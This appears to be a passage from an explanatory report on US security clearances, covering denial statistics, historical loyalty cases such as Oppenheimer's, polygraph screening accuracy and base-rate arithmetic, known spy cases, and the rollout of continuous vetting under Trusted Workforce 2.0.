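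Even a precise denial rate would leave out many people. Applicants may withdraw when they expect a problem, and DOHA normally drops a contractor's case if the employer withdraws its sponsorship before the hearing. Neither counts as a denial. GAO found in 2014 that the Defense and Homeland Security departments could count revocations but not the employees who had received notice of a proposed one. A denial rate may also be low because employers screen out doubtful candidates first and most applicants have ordinary records.

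DCSA's figures for 2012 to 2020 cover about 5.4 million adjudicative actions, of which some 96,000 involved psychological issues. Adjudicators denied or revoked eligibility on psychological grounds alone in 62 of those 96,000 cases, or about one in 1,500. *Mental health not costing many troops security clearances, data shows* (Winkie, 2023) reports a similar pattern in later Defense Department data, with refusals on psychological grounds far rarer than on others.

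Under the guidelines, adjudicators may not hold counselling in itself against anyone, though someone whose depression leads to debts or drinking may lose a clearance under a guideline other than the one on psychological conditions. Many service members still avoid counselling for fear of losing their clearance, so some people are working without treatment that would have made them more reliable.

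### Two failures in judging loyalty

Rules that seem careful have produced bad decisions when the people applying them had a false idea of what disloyalty looks like. The largest example is the removal of gay employees under Executive Order 10450 of 1953. A Senate committee had argued in 1950 that gay employees were vulnerable to blackmail, and its chief example was Alfred Redl, an Austrian officer who spied for Russia before the First World War.

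Treating homosexuality as a security risk helped create the danger of blackmail that the policy was supposed to prevent. A gay official could lose his job if anyone found out, so a blackmailer had something to threaten him with. The threat would have been far weaker if his employer had known and not cared. The evidence for the policy was also poor. *Homosexuality and Personnel Security* (Sarbin, 1991), written for a Defense Department research centre, examined 117 Americans known to have spied since 1945. Six were gay, and Sarbin found no sign that blackmail had driven any of them.

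Courts were slow to help gay employees and applicants. The Army Map Service dismissed the astronomer Frank Kameny in 1957, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case. The civil service dropped its general ban on gay employees in 1975, but clearance officials kept giving gay applicants extra scrutiny. A federal appeals court upheld that practice in 1990, in *High Tech Gays v. Defense Industrial Security Clearance Office*, largely because the Defense Department said that foreign intelligence services targeted gay people. The court did not require the department to show that the targeting had worked.

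In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access, and in December the Atomic Energy Commission sent him a list of charges. Most of the charges concerned Communist friends and relatives, whom the commission had known about when it cleared him in 1947. The last charge was that he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

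One charge against Oppenheimer had substance. In 1943 he told security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, but he had waited months to do it and made up part of the story to protect a friend, Haakon Chevalier. He admitted this at the hearing. An adjudicator today would treat his conduct as serious under Guideline E, though it was eleven years old at the time of the hearing.

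The hearing gave Oppenheimer little chance to answer the charges. The board spent days reading his FBI file before the hearing began, but his lawyers had no clearance and could not see it. The FBI tapped his telephone and passed what it learned about his defence to Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman and an old opponent. The commission's lawyer then confronted Oppenheimer with transcripts of his 1943 interviews that the defence had never seen. The board's majority found him loyal but cited his attitude to the hydrogen bomb as a reason to doubt his future usefulness to national security. The commission dropped that ground in its final ruling, which it issued the day before his consultant's contract was due to expire.

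When Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the ruling in December 2022, she relied mainly on the commission's breaches of its own regulations and did not hold a new hearing on the merits. It is still possible to argue that Oppenheimer's false story in 1943 justified some loss of trust, but the commission's procedure is much harder to defend.

### Erring on the side of security

The case for resolving doubt against the applicant rests on unequal costs. A refused engineer loses a job and perhaps a career, while a spy in the same job may get agents killed or give away a weapon that cost billions. Let p be the chance that an applicant would betray her trust, H the harm if she did, and C the cost of refusing someone who would have served faithfully. Refusal is the better choice when pH is larger than (1 − p)C, that is, when

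p > C / (C + H).

If C is $200,000 and H is $500 million, the threshold is about one in 2,500, so an official who is 99.9 per cent sure that an applicant is trustworthy should still turn her down. If the job exposes only $2 million worth of secrets, the threshold rises to one in eleven. The rule makes good sense for the most sensitive posts but much less for routine Secret work. The guidelines nevertheless use the same wording for both.

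The formula also helps show where the rule goes wrong. Every applicant carries some risk, so "any doubt" cannot literally mean any. A particular fact should matter only if it raises p above the threshold. But nobody can measure p for one person when the odds are one in thousands, so officials rely on what seems suspicious. In the cases of gay employees, the suspicious fact had no known connection with spying, so thousands of people lost their jobs with little or no gain in security. Something similar may be happening on a smaller scale with applicants who have family abroad, since they often speak the languages that intelligence agencies need.

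Defenders of the rule can answer that adjudicators make mistakes either way and that a refused applicant can usually find other work. Some can, but Greene's whole field depended on defence contracts. A strict rule also gives people a reason to hide debts or avoid a psychiatrist.

Officials can often resolve doubt about what an applicant did by showing her the evidence and letting her answer it, and doing so does little harm to national security except when a source needs protecting. Doubt about what she will do with a secret remains even after the best hearing, and here the argument for erring on the side of security is strong. Greene and Oppenheimer suffered largely because officials applied that argument to doubts about what they had done.

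## Polygraph screening and the problem of rare betrayal

Adjudicators judge applicants on what they have done and what other people say about them. Some agencies also use a polygraph, which records how a person's body responds during questioning. If Dana Keller had applied to the CIA or the National Security Agency, she would have taken a polygraph test before starting work and again every few years. Many people in special access programmes also take one, and some staff in nuclear command posts are tested at random. Most people with a Secret clearance never take one. A 1988 law bars most private employers from screening staff this way, but it exempts the government.

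### What the polygraph measures

A polygraph records breathing, pulse, blood pressure and sweating. Nobody has found a bodily response that occurs only when a person lies, so the examiner infers lying from comparisons. She first goes through every question with the examinee. She then mixes "relevant" questions, such as whether he has ever given secrets to a foreign government, with "comparison" questions that she expects to make almost anyone uneasy, or that she has told him to answer with a lie. In theory, a spy reacts more strongly to the relevant questions and a loyal employee to the comparison ones. If she sees a possible problem in the charts, she asks him to explain it.

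A loyal employee may also react strongly to a question about spying, because he knows what will happen if he is not believed. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), still the main scientific review of the subject, cites evidence that truthful people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already think them guilty.

Police use the polygraph after a crime, when they can ask a suspect a clear question such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" An examiner who screens employees has no incident to ask about. She has to ask whether someone has ever disclosed classified information, and an honest engineer may wonder whether a careless remark at a conference counts. The committee saw no sign that any agency had a clear and stable standard for judging the answers. Screening applicants adds another difficulty, because the agency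 wants to know what they will do in the job and the examiner can only ask about the past.

### The 2003 review

The review grew out of a scandal at the Energy Department. In March 1999 the department dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom investigators suspected of passing warhead secrets to China. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling data. Cumming (2003) reports in *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* that the department began planning its first polygraph screening programme that month, for about 800 employees. Congress made testing mandatory in October.

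The committee found 57 studies that it could use to measure the polygraph's accuracy. All of them concerned specific incidents, and only four added screening questions. Most were laboratory experiments in which volunteers lied about a mock crime they had committed, with little at stake if caught. Field studies used real suspects, but the researchers often had no independent way to establish who had lied, and some examiners already knew the other evidence. Most of the relevant studies fell below the standard that the main federal science agencies require for funding. Only one field study directly examined the screening of applicants, and it was flawed. The committee called the evidence overall "scanty and scientifically weak".

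The committee measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect test. The median was about 0.86 in the laboratory studies and 0.89 in the few field studies. The committee thought both kinds of study overstated how well examiners do in real investigations, and it expected screening to be less accurate still. It concluded that examiners using specific-incident tests tell lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection".

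To show what this means for screening, the committee imagined an agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It generously assumed that the test had an accuracy index of 0.90 and that none of the spies had been trained to beat it. The agency can choose how suspicious a chart must look for someone to fail.

| | Spies | Loyal employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive threshold: fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
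| Sensitive threshold: pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Strict threshold: fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Strict threshold: pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |

The sensitive threshold catches most of the spies but puts almost a sixth of the loyal staff under suspicion. The strict one puts few loyal staff under suspicion but misses eight of the ten spies. It classifies 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, which is less than the 99.9 per cent an agency would get right by trusting everyone without testing them.

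The committee concluded that federal agencies should not rely on the polygraph to screen employees. The Energy Department stopped giving applicants and staff polygraph tests without a specific cause on 30 October 2006 (Cumming, 2007), but the intelligence agencies continued the practice.

### How many of the people who fail are spies

Three quantities determine the answer. Let b be the base rate, the share of the screened population who are spies. Let d be the detection rate, the share of spies who fail the test, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of loyal people who fail it. Out of N people, Nb are spies, and Nbd of them fail. The other N(1 − b) are loyal, and N(1 − b)f of them fail. The share of failures who are spies is therefore

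bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

If one in 1,000 people tested is a spy, and the sensitive threshold flags 80 percent of spies and 16 percent of everyone else, the chance that a flagged person is a spy is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), or about one in 200. At the strict threshold, the chance is two in 41, or about one in 21.

In the committee's example, a much better test, one that caught nine spies in ten and wrongly failed only one loyal employee in a hundred, would flag 9 spies and about 100 loyal people. A person who failed would still have only about one chance in 12 of being a spy. A test that caught 80 per cent of spies would have to wrongly fail fewer than 8 loyal employees in 10,000 before a person who failed was more likely than not to be a spy.

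Real spies are probably much rarer than one in a thousand. In *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) count 35 Americans now known to have been spying, or trying to, in the peak year of 1985. The Defense Department had 4.3 million people with clearances that year, or about 120,000 for each known spy. This is a rough estimate because some of the 35 had no clearance and nobody knows how many other spies went undetected. If only one spy in ten was ever discovered, the rate would be about one in 12,000.

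| Test | Spies caught | Loyal staff wrongly failed | Chance that a person who fails is a spy, if 1 in 1,000 are spies | The same, if 1 in 100,000 are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph, sensitive threshold | 80% | 16% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Polygraph, strict threshold | 20% | 0.4% | 1 in 21 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Imagined better test | 90% | 1% | 1 in 12 | 1 in 1,100 |

The same arithmetic applies to any screen for rare deceit, including lie detectors for AI systems.

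A screening test can be useful even if few of the people who fail it are guilty. Doctors accept many false alarms from some scans because a biopsy can then settle the question, and investigating 200 people to find one spy might be worthwhile if that spy could expose every agent the CIA had in Moscow. The committee objected that the polygraph has no follow-up test like a biopsy. Investigators who find nothing on an employee who failed can't conclude that the employee is loyal, because they would also find nothing on a careful spy.

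Passing the polygraph is also weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. At the strict threshold, passing lowers the chance that she is one from 10 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000.

### When people turn

The Defense Department set up its Personnel Security Research Center in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold codes to the Soviet Union for 17 years. Its researchers have collected public records on Americans who have spied, or tried to, since 1947. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) analysed 209 of these people, grouped by the year they began.

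| | Began 1947–79 (68 people) | Began 1980–89 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money was the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause was the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Aged 40 or over at the start | 24% | 24% | 51% |
| Held no clearance at the start | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Intercepted before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
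| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Some of these changes come from how Herbig chose her cases. The latest group includes more leakers and people who broke export laws, many of whom never needed a clearance. Herbig finds the fall in long spying careers encouraging, but the figures don't yet justify much optimism, because someone who began in 2005 and was still spying undetected ten years later would be missing from the table.

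Herbig and Wiskoff, working with the first 150 cases, concluded that very few people apply for access to secrets intending to betray them, which is the most important finding for the design of a screening test. They gave no exact count, and press reports are a poor guide to what someone intended when he started the job. Still, Charney (2014) reaches a similar view in *The Psychology of Espionage*, writing that an organisation may on rare occasion hire someone who is hiding a plan to spy, but that more often an employee runs into trouble later and comes to see spying as a way out.

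If that is right, most of these people would have passed even a perfect lie detector test when they applied, because they could truthfully have said they had no plans to spy. An entry test can catch only the few who arrive with a plan, and such people must be even rarer among applicants than spies are among the staff.

Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers, a university teacher, in the late 1970s and told him to look for a government job with access to secrets. He joined the State Department, obtained a Top Secret clearance and spied without pay for about 30 years, with help from his wife, Gwendolyn.

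Repeating the check after hiring makes more sense, but its record is also discouraging. Herbig and Wiskoff found at least six people who obtained or kept clearances while spying. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations while selling documents to the Soviet Union and East Germany and living well beyond his pay. Investigators noticed the debts of David Boone, an Army codebreaker, and took away his access in 1990, but they did not know he had been spying since 1988. The FBI did not catch him until 1998.

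About a quarter of the 150 had gone through a divorce, a bereavement or another personal crisis shortly before they tried to spy. Herbig and Wiskoff are rightly cautious about this figure, since many people with clearances have such crises in any given year.

### Ames, Montes and Hanssen

Aldrich Ames worked on Soviet counterintelligence at the CIA. In April 1985 he began selling the names of the agency's Soviet sources to the KGB, and at least ten of them died as a result. The CIA gave him a routine polygraph in May 1986. One question was whether he had given away classified information, and another was whether a foreign service had ever tried to recruit him. He reacted to the second. He said that his job involved dealing with Soviet officials and that he worried they might approach him in Rome, where he was about to move. The examiner accepted this explanation.

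Ames's next test was in April 1991. The first session did not satisfy the examiners, but they called him back within days and passed him. By then he had bought a house for $540,000 in cash and a colleague had reported that he was spending far more than his salary, but the examiners did not have that information. Ames later said that the KGB had advised him to sleep well, relax and get on with the examiner. The FBI arrested him in February 1994, after an investigation that drew heavily on his bank records.

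Marta Velazquez, a fellow student, recruited Ana Montes to spy for Cuba in 1984. According to Herbig, the two women flew secretly to Cuba in March 1985 by way of Madrid and Prague, and Cuban officers trained them in coded radio messages and gave them practice polygraphs. Montes joined the Defense Intelligence Agency later that year and became its leading analyst on Cuba. In 1994 she passed an agency polygraph with questions about espionage, sabotage, unauthorised disclosures and foreign contacts. An investigator questioned her in 1996 after a colleague raised doubts about her, but dropped the matter. The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001, after nearly 17 years of spying.

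Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001, and the bureau never gave him a polygraph. It had started testing new recruits in the 1990s but did not test most serving agents. Defenders of the polygraph often cite his case, though it is not evidence that a test would have caught him. The hunt for him is some evidence of how investigators use results. For years the FBI wrongly suspected a CIA officer, Brian Kelley, and when he passed a polygraph, some investigators took this as a sign of how well he had trained himself.

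Ames and Montes both passed while guilty, as four in five spies would be expected to do under the strict threshold. Reading the charts better might have helped with Ames, whose 1986 chart showed a reaction, but it would have helped less with Montes, who had rehearsed. The committee had warned about this kind of preparation. A person can deliberately alter every response that the polygraph records, and people being trained by a foreign service have the most reason to learn how.

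### The case for screening

Polygraph screening has had at least one clear success. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994, did not pass a routine polygraph in October 1995. Investigators looked into his travel and finances and put him under surveillance, and the FBI arrested him in November 1996. He had spied for less than two and a half years, compared with almost nine for Ames. The polygraph prompted the inquiry, but the case against him rested on the other evidence. The committee thought agencies should use a failed test this way, if they used it at all.

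It is hard to say how often this happens. Herbig lists the known ways in which the authorities detected her 209 cases. Surveillance and tips account for about three fifths of them, while suspicious polygraph results appear only in a mixed "other" category. The authorities often conceal how they caught someone, so the polygraph's real share may be larger.

Defenders also argue that people confess during polygraph examinations. The committee accepted this on the basis of field reports, and O'Neill (2026), who took about a dozen polygraphs in 27 years at the CIA, describes it in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*. He has seen strong applicants volunteer minor security lapses, undeclared relationships and decades-old drug use because an examiner hinted at an anomaly in the chart. Such admissions are real information, however accurate or inaccurate the polygraph is. But they come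 mostly from anxious and fairly honest people, and an applicant trained by Cuba would have no reason to make one.

The evidence on deterrence is thinner, because nobody can count the people who decided not to spy or not to apply. The committee thought some deterrence likely, but said it depends on people believing that the test works, whether or not it does. Screening, or the fear of it, can also push someone toward spying. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence company Northrop, was deep in debt after his marriage failed, and he expected to lose his clearance and his job in an upcoming reinvestigation. In 1984 he tried to sell documents on stealth aircraft to FBI agents he thought were Soviet. Edward Lee Howard did more damage. After the CIA dismissed him over drug use revealed by a polygraph, he took revenge by selling secrets to the Soviet Union. He fled there in 1985.

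The remaining defence is that the polygraph is only one input among several. This is sound in principle, since two weak, independent pieces of evidence are worth more than one, but the committee looked for serious research on combining the polygraph with other checks and found none. Agencies also do not always treat the result as only one input. O'Neill writes that some have halted clearances because someone reacted strongly to a question, even with no disqualifying conduct documented.

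Little has changed in the science since 2003. In 2011 the American Polygraph Association, the examiners' professional body, combined studies of the techniques it endorses and reported that examiners were right in about 87 per cent of the cases they decided. Most of those studies again concerned specific incidents. The psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the newer research in 2019 and found no reason to revise the committee's judgement.

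### From spies to leakers

For decades agencies used the polygraph mainly to screen people for sensitive jobs, testing them on a schedule and asking about espionage and serious misconduct. In 2025 the Trump administration began using it to find people who had talked to the press. O'Neill describes a wave of tests across the executive branch that year to expose minor leaks. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the FBI had asked some senior employees whether they had said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel.

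Salon's *Pete Hegseth's polygraph theater* (2026), a hostile opinion piece with a useful chronology, says that in October 2025 the defence secretary's team proposed random polygraph tests for more than 5,000 people in his office and on the Joint Staff. At the committee's sensitive threshold, testing 5,000 people would flag about 800 innocent ones.

In the summer of 2026 the Pentagon tried to find out who had told reporters that the war with Iran was using up American stocks of advanced missiles. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reports that several dozen officials took polygraph tests, including commanders of American forces abroad. Two of its sources said that nobody had failed the questions about leaking. *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests*, by Swan, Entous and Haberman, reports that investigators then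 tested about 50 members of the Joint Staff in August.

A leak inquiry suits the polygraph better than routine screening does, because examiners can ask about a known event and have a short list of suspects. Suppose exactly one of 50 people is the leaker. At the sensitive threshold, examiners would probably flag the leaker along with about eight innocent colleagues, and each person flagged would have about one chance in 11 of being guilty. At the strict threshold, the leaker would pass four times out of five. A clean result from everyone is therefore weak evidence that nobody in the group talked.

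### Why nobody knows how well clearances work

The calculations above need a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Researchers have at least tried to estimate these for the polygraph, but nobody has a credible figure for either rate for the clearance system as a whole, with its questionnaires, interviews and thirteen guidelines.

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many spies applied and how many the system turned away. Officials know about the approved spies who were later caught, but they cannot distinguish undetected spies from loyal employees, and they do not follow up on the people they refuse.

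Studies of convicted spies do not fill the gap. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80 per cent of their 150 cases had shown at least one kind of behaviour that the guidelines treat as a concern, such as heavy drinking, debt or close ties abroad. That figure would support the guidelines only if loyal employees showed such behaviour less often. Herbig and Wiskoff had no comparison group, and they say that these behaviours cannot by themselves predict espionage. Caught spies are also a skewed sample, because careless ones are easier to catch. The 1980s cases include many young servicemen whom the FBI intercepted on their first attempt.

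Spying is so rare that even an ideal study of polygraph screening would be hard to carry out. Researchers would need roughly 60 known spies to estimate a detection rate to within about ten percentage points. If one person in 100,000 is a spy, they would have to follow six million people to find that many, which is more than the number of people with clearances or equivalent eligibility.

Smaller studies could follow people who were cleared after an initial refusal. Some applicants whom one agency refuses later get a clearance from another, and some contractors win their hearings. Researchers could compare their later conduct with that of people who had no trouble getting cleared. Security violations and dismissals are common enough to count, so such a study could test whether the guidelines predict them. It would measure reliability much better than loyalty. Someone like Montes, whom the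 Defense Intelligence Agency regarded as a model employee, would have appeared very reliable.

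## Continuous vetting and Trusted Workforce 2.0

Few Americans known to have spied seem to have sought a clearance in order to spy, so agencies have to keep checking people after hiring them. Until recently, agencies did this on a fixed schedule.

### The gap between checks

The Defense Department repeated its background checks on about four million people every five to ten years, according to Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021). The interval was five years for Top Secret holders and ten for Secret holders. When cases piled up, officials extended the Top Secret interval to six years, according to Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job board for cleared workers.

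Suppose a cleared engineer is equally likely to be arrested on any day between two checks T years apart. If she is arrested t years after the first check, the next one comes T − t years later, so the average delay is T/2 years. The chance that the delay is longer than a year is (T − 1)/T.

| Check | Average wait | Chance of waiting more than a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every ten years | 5 years | 90% |
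| Every six years | 3 years | 83% |
| Every five years | 2.5 years | 80% |
| Automated search of records | Days for an arrest, a month or two for a debt | Close to nil, if the record reaches the database |

Debts take longer to appear than arrests because lenders usually wait until a payment is 30 days late before reporting it.

If 2 per cent of cleared people a year had an arrest or a serious debt and none of them reported it, about one in ten of those reinvestigated every ten years would at any moment have a problem that no official had seen. If officials saw each problem within a fortnight, the figure would be less than one in 1,000. The questionnaire also limited most questions about conduct to the previous seven years, so even when reinvestigated, a Secret holder did not have to list a minor arrest from the first three years of a ten-year cycle.

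Cleared people must report such events themselves, and many do not. According to ClearanceJobs Blog's *Security Clearance Process*, automated checks on contractors' staff in part of fiscal year 2021 produced 19,000 alerts on 14,000 people, mostly about crime and money. About 8,000 of those people had not reported the problem.

### What officials knew about Aaron Alexis

On 16 September 2013 Aaron Alexis, a computer technician working for a Navy contractor, shot and killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard before police killed him. He had a Secret clearance and a valid pass to the building. The Navy had granted the clearance in March 2008, so his next reinvestigation was not due until 2018.

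Seattle police arrested Alexis in 2004 for shooting out the tyres of a construction worker's car. He left the arrest off his clearance form, but a fingerprint check revealed it. An investigator for the Office of Personnel Management, which ran most background investigations at the time, asked him about it. The office then told the Navy that he had "deflated" the tyres. The Hill's *DOD left in the dark on Navy Yard shooter’s criminal past* quotes a Navy official who said the office's report contained no reference to a gun.

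The Seattle police report mentioned the gun and Alexis's description of a "black-out" fuelled by anger, but the investigators never saw the report. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Slipping Through the Cracks* (2014), Seattle's was one of 450 police departments that gave federal investigators little or no information. The OPM told Congress after the shooting that its file on Alexis had met every applicable standard, so the standards allowed an investigator to close a case like this without the police report.

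| What happened | Who knew | What reached the adjudicators |
|---|---|---|
| 2004: Alexis shot out a man's tyres | Seattle police | An arrest for deflating tyres |
| 2008 and 2010: police arrested him twice while he served in the Navy Reserve, the second time after his gun went off in his flat | Local police and his commanders | Nothing |
| August 2013: he told police in Rhode Island that he heard voices and that people were following him | Local police, police at the nearby Navy base and his employer | Nothing |

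Alexis left the Navy in 2011 with an honourable discharge, though his commanders had first sought a less favourable one. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the Pentagon let him keep his clearance as a contractor without a new investigation. After the episode in Rhode Island, his employer took him off the job for a few days and then sent him back without telling the government.

The Defense Department's own review concluded that the Navy and the employer could have prevented the shooting. That is easier to say in hindsight, but an adjudicator who knew about two arrests involving guns, one of them hidden, would have had good grounds to withdraw the clearance.

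Automated checks would probably have caught Aaron Alexis's arrests in 2008 and 2010. They would not have supplied the missing details of his 2004 arrest, which were in a local police file. They would also have missed the clearest warning, in August 2013, because Rhode Island police did not arrest him, so only the people who had dealt with him could have reported it.

### The end of the periodic reinvestigation

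Two months after the Navy Yard shooting, an independent panel recommended in the Department of Defense's *Security From Within* (2013) that the department adopt "continuous evaluation", use better data in investigations and cut the number of Secret clearances. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Investigation says Navy Yard rampage could have been prevented* (2014), Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel then ordered officials to check people with clearances against law enforcement databases. In 2017 President Obama amended the 1995 order on clearances to require continuous evaluation of everyone eligible for access to classified information.

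The Performance Accountability Council started Trusted Workforce 2.0 in March 2018, after agencies had repeatedly missed their deadlines for deciding clearances. The reform covers the new tiers and questionnaire as well as continuous vetting, which the council is introducing in stages. In the first stage, 1.25, software searches criminal and terrorism records. Stage 1.5 adds checks for suspicious financial activity and foreign travel (DCSA, 2022). National security staff are now at stage 1.5, and the council expects them to reach 2.0 in fiscal year 2028 if the new computer system is ready.

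The Defense Department finished enrolling its clearance holders in continuous vetting in October 2021. The 1995 order still requires periodic reinvestigation, but the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Personnel Management decided in February 2020 that enrolment in an approved programme satisfies that requirement. Agencies asked for 7,716 reinvestigations in the first three months of 2025 and 73 in the spring of 2026. At the end of June 2026 DCSA stopped offering reinvestigations, with a few exceptions.

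Under DCSA's (2026) rules for contractors, cleared employees must still submit updated questionnaires, now every five years regardless of clearance level. People with Secret clearances previously did so every ten years.

### From enrolment to decision

Suppose Dana Keller, the radar engineer with the hospital bills, won her hearing and has held a Top Secret clearance for two years. Her employer has enrolled her with DCSA, which provides continuous vetting for most of the government. Some agencies use the Director of National Intelligence's separate system. Software checks her details against criminal, terrorism, financial and travel data and public records such as court filings.

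The FBI's Rap Back service alerts an agency when someone it has cleared is arrested. The FBI keeps the fingerprints from each enrolled person's background check and compares them with the prints that police departments send in. If police in another state arrest a clearance holder for drunk driving and send in her fingerprints, the FBI matches them and notifies the agency that cleared her. Without Rap Back, the agency would learn of the arrest only when it next searched the FBI's records. The service depends on police taking fingerprints and forwarding them, which they do not always do for minor offences. The council planned to begin enrolling contractors' staff by March 2026.

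A DCSA analyst then validates the alert by confirming that the arrested woman is Keller and not someone with a similar name, looking for any report she has already made, and judging whether the matter is serious enough to pursue. If it is, investigators get the police report and ask Keller for her side.

An adjudicator applies the same thirteen guidelines as before. Keller will probably keep her clearance after one arrest with no sign of a wider problem, especially if she reported it on the Monday. If investigators find two earlier incidents that she hid, the agency may suspend her access while it decides whether to revoke her eligibility.

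DCSA publicises its successes. In July 2021 it received an alert about a warrant for attempted murder one day after the incident. The 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting* quotes a DCSA official as saying that the person's next reinvestigation was five and a half years away. Police arrested the person, who lost access. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports an alert that January about an employee whom another agency was investigating over a suspected plot against American facilities. Through the alert, the people responsible for the employee's clearance learned what others in the government already knew. In light of the Alexis case, sharing such information may be the most useful thing the system does.

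### How many alerts, and what became of them

Czyz told Congress that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Jones measured the bars on a later chart that gives no figures and estimated that new alerts peaked near 125,000 in the summer of 2025, then fell to about 50,000 a quarter. The council has not explained the drop. At that lower rate, 100 enrolled people produce about 1.1 new alerts a quarter, or four to five a year, though one person may set off several.

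Nobody seems to have published the share of alerts that end in suspension or revocation. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* sorts alerts only by whether someone had already reported the matter. The closest figure is the number of pending investigations that began with an alert, which rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring of 2026. Many alerts therefore need more than a brief review, but the figure does not show how those cases end.

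Contractors want better figures on continuous vetting too. On 2 September 2026 LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the defence contractor ManTech, told a joint committee of officials and industry that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new posts or programmes (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). Industry representatives asked which kinds of alert DCSA receives and how long it takes to resolve them. They also wanted DCSA to involve a company's security officer earlier, because the officer usually knows where employees are and whether they still work for the company.

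Tom Giancoli of DCSA replied that the agency was collecting more information and had trouble reaching some of the people concerned. Roughly a quarter of those enrolled work for contractors. Jamison puts their number at 948,000 and ClearanceJobs at 984,000, so one of them probably swapped two digits.

The Department of Homeland Security told the committee that it had handled over 500,000 alerts in the previous quarter, with an average review time of 13 days, and had rated 92 per cent low risk, 6 per cent medium and 2 per cent high. This total is about ten times Jones's estimate for the whole government, so the department must be counting something broader, perhaps every database match before anyone filters out the trivial ones. Agencies' totals cannot be compared or added together until they all count the same thing.

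Even the figures that the contractors asked for would not show whether continuous vetting finds people who should lose their clearances. To show that, DCSA would have to publish the number of alerts it validated, the number it investigated and the outcome of each investigation, broken down by type of record. It must already have most of this data, since it makes the decisions. GAO has two reviews of continuous vetting under way, which it expected to publish in the autumn of 2026.

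### How far enrolment has got

According to the council's report for the second quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in March, 74 per cent of the vetted workforce was enrolled, but only 35 per cent of staff in non-sensitive public trust posts were. The council had planned to enrol all public trust staff by September 2025. Officials blamed delays at several large agencies and cut their own rating of the work on managing risk from "fair" to "poor".

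By the end of June, 78 per cent of the whole workforce and 54 per cent of public trust staff were enrolled, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The rating stayed at "poor". The Department of Homeland Security had agreed to speed up its enrolments, and the council expected agencies to finish most of the public trust group by the end of 2026. Agencies were also recounting that group after job cuts. A smaller total would raise the percentage even without new enrolments, so part of any increase in the next report may come from the recount.

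Staff in low-risk posts will be the last to enter continuous vetting. The council plans to offer it to them by September 2027 and to cover the whole workforce by September 2028. It now expects to finish the entire reform that month, although in 2018 it had aimed for September 2026.

### The computer system behind the reform

Much of that delay comes from the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), a computer system that the Defense Department began building in 2016. Hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management's systems the year before and stolen vetting files on more than 22 million people. The department wanted a secure replacement that would run every step from questionnaire to continuous vetting, and planned to finish it in 2019.

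It missed that date. DCSA took over the project in October 2020 and promised to deliver the initial functions by the end of fiscal year 2023 and retire the old systems a year later. It missed those dates too and paused the work in early 2024. It is now modernising the old programmes and moving their data to the cloud instead of building everything anew. It aims to finish that work in fiscal year 2027 and retire the old equipment in 2028.

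The department spent $2.4 billion between fiscal years 2017 and 2024, about $1.1 billion on developing NBIS and about $1.3 billion on keeping the old systems running. It expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. GAO judged the latest cost estimate reliable but the schedule unreliable. DCSA had not worked out the critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay holds up the finish, or calculated how likely it was to meet its dates. Officials answered that a critical path does not suit their way of developing software, in small steps that they revise as they go. The project's record makes that answer less persuasive. Since April 2025, the council has pushed back at least 46 per cent of the milestones that depend on NBIS.

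Continuous vetting therefore still runs on the old systems. In a GAO survey, a third of agencies said the delays had disrupted their use of it.

### Two speeds for the same clearance

Officials and journalists quote different figures for how long a Top Secret clearance takes. Two of the most common are 57 days and 206 days, and both are genuine.

The 57-day figure, from the end of March 2026, covers only DCSA's investigation and leaves out the paperwork before it and the adjudication after it. The 206-day figure is the government-wide average for the whole process in the first three months of 2025, from the day an agency first asks the applicant for information to the day it records a decision.

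Both also leave out the slowest tenth of cases, under a "fastest 90 per cent" rule that Congress set in 2004. This can make waits look much shorter. If nine applicants wait 60 days and a tenth waits 400, the average for the fastest 90 per cent is 60 days, while the average for everyone is 94. In mid-2026 the council began reporting all cases.

| What officials timed | Cases | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
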